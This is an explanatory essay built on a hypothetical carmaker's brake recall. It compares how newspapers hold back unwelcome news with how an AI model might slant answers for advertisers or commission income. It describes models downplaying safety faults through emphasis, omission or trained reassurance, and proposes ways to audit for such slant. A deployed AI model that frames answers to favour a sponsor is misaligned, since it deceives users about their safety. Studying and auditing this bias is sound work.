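Ardley, an invented carmaker, recalls 400,000 of its Heron cars because a leak can make the brakes fail. It spends $100,000 a month on ads in the Harbour Post, or $1.2 million a year, which is 12% of the Post's revenue. The monthly figure is about the average a carmaker spent at a newspaper in the recall study, though a paper as small as the Post would probably get less.

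The editor first has to decide how to report the recall itself. Assume, as in the story about old meat at Pellow's, that a full report would lead Ardley to cut its ads by 30%, a loss of $360,000. If the Post ignores the recall, 4% of readers find out and cancel, which costs $400,000. The regulator has announced the recall and the Inland Courier will probably report it, so the Post reports it too.

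A month later, a reporter learns that local dealers have run out of parts and that hundreds of people are still driving Herons with faulty brakes. No official has announced this and no rival has the story. If only 1% of readers would find out that the Post had held the story back, dropping it costs the paper $100,000, while printing it still costs $360,000. The editor is unlikely to make this calculation, but may know what Ardley's ads pay for and decide that readers have heard enough about the Heron. This would fit the finding that newspapers held back most in the month after a recall. A researcher could still find the gap in the Post's coverage by searching its archive years later.

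Suppose someone who has found a cheap second-hand Heron asks an assistant, "Is this car safe?" A good answer would mention the recall and explain how to check whether this car has had the repair. Beattie and colleagues note that American sellers of used cars don't have to disclose recalls, so the buyer may have no other warning. What the assistant's operator stands to gain depends on how advertising money reaches it.

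Carmakers already advertise in ChatGPT. AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were but it was wrong* names Ford among the first advertisers, and BMW and Volkswagen had the most car ads in Evertune's sample. If the ad system works as OpenAI describes, an Ardley ad beside the answer can't affect what the answer says about the brakes. There may be no ad at all, since few questions about a product's qualities attract one.

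Ardley probably wouldn't want its ad below an account of its faulty brakes anyway. Evertune mentions reports that OpenAI is working on a way for advertisers to avoid chosen contexts. Chrysler once wanted magazines to warn it about provocative articles in advance, and such a tool would automate something similar. It would spare OpenAI a quarrel with Ardley, but OpenAI would then earn less from frank answers about safety than from cheerful ones about fuel economy. We can only guess whether that would ever influence the model.

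Suppose the operator earns a $200 commission whenever a user buys a car through the assistant. Of every 1,000 people who ask about the Heron, 100 buy it if the answer is reassuring and 60 buy it if the answer is frank.

| | Cars sold | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring answer | 100 | $20,000 |
| Frank answer, only Ardley pays | 60 | $12,000 |
| Frank answer, all carmakers pay | 80 | $16,000 |

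In the last row, half of the 40 people put off by the recall buy another make through the assistant. A commission that every carmaker pays therefore halves the operator's loss from being frank about the recall. It doesn't remove the loss, because some people keep their old car. These numbers are invented, and a buyer whose brakes later failed could cost the operator far more than $200.

A line in the system prompt favouring the company is most likely on the website of an Ardley dealer, where the operator might tell the model to guide customers towards a test drive. Nobody seems to have tested how such an instruction affects answers about a safety recall. In the flight experiments, models favoured the sponsor through emphasis, not false statements. A model might similarly begin with the Heron's excellent crash-test rating and mention the brakes in the last sentence. The payday loan results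 suggest that the answer would depend heavily on which AI model the dealer chose. An outsider could detect this slant by asking the same assistant about another make with a similar recall.

**Training.** An operator could reward a model for answers that lead to test drives. The model might then learn to reassure people about cars in general, even if no instruction mentioned Ardley or recalls. Qiu and Mei call this kind of influence content framing, and point out that users can't easily detect or contest an omission. This is the least studied of the four routes, so we don't know how far such a model would play down a dangerous fault.

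Comparing answers about different car makes wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would be equally lenient toward all of them. But recalls are easier to check than most subjects because the regulator publishes a complete list. A researcher could ask about several hundred recalled cars and count how often the assistant fails to mention the fault. Some omissions wouldn't suggest bias, since a model without web access has no information about recalls issued after its training. A high rate of omissions among older recalls would show that the answers were unsafe to rely on, but not whether advertising was the reason.
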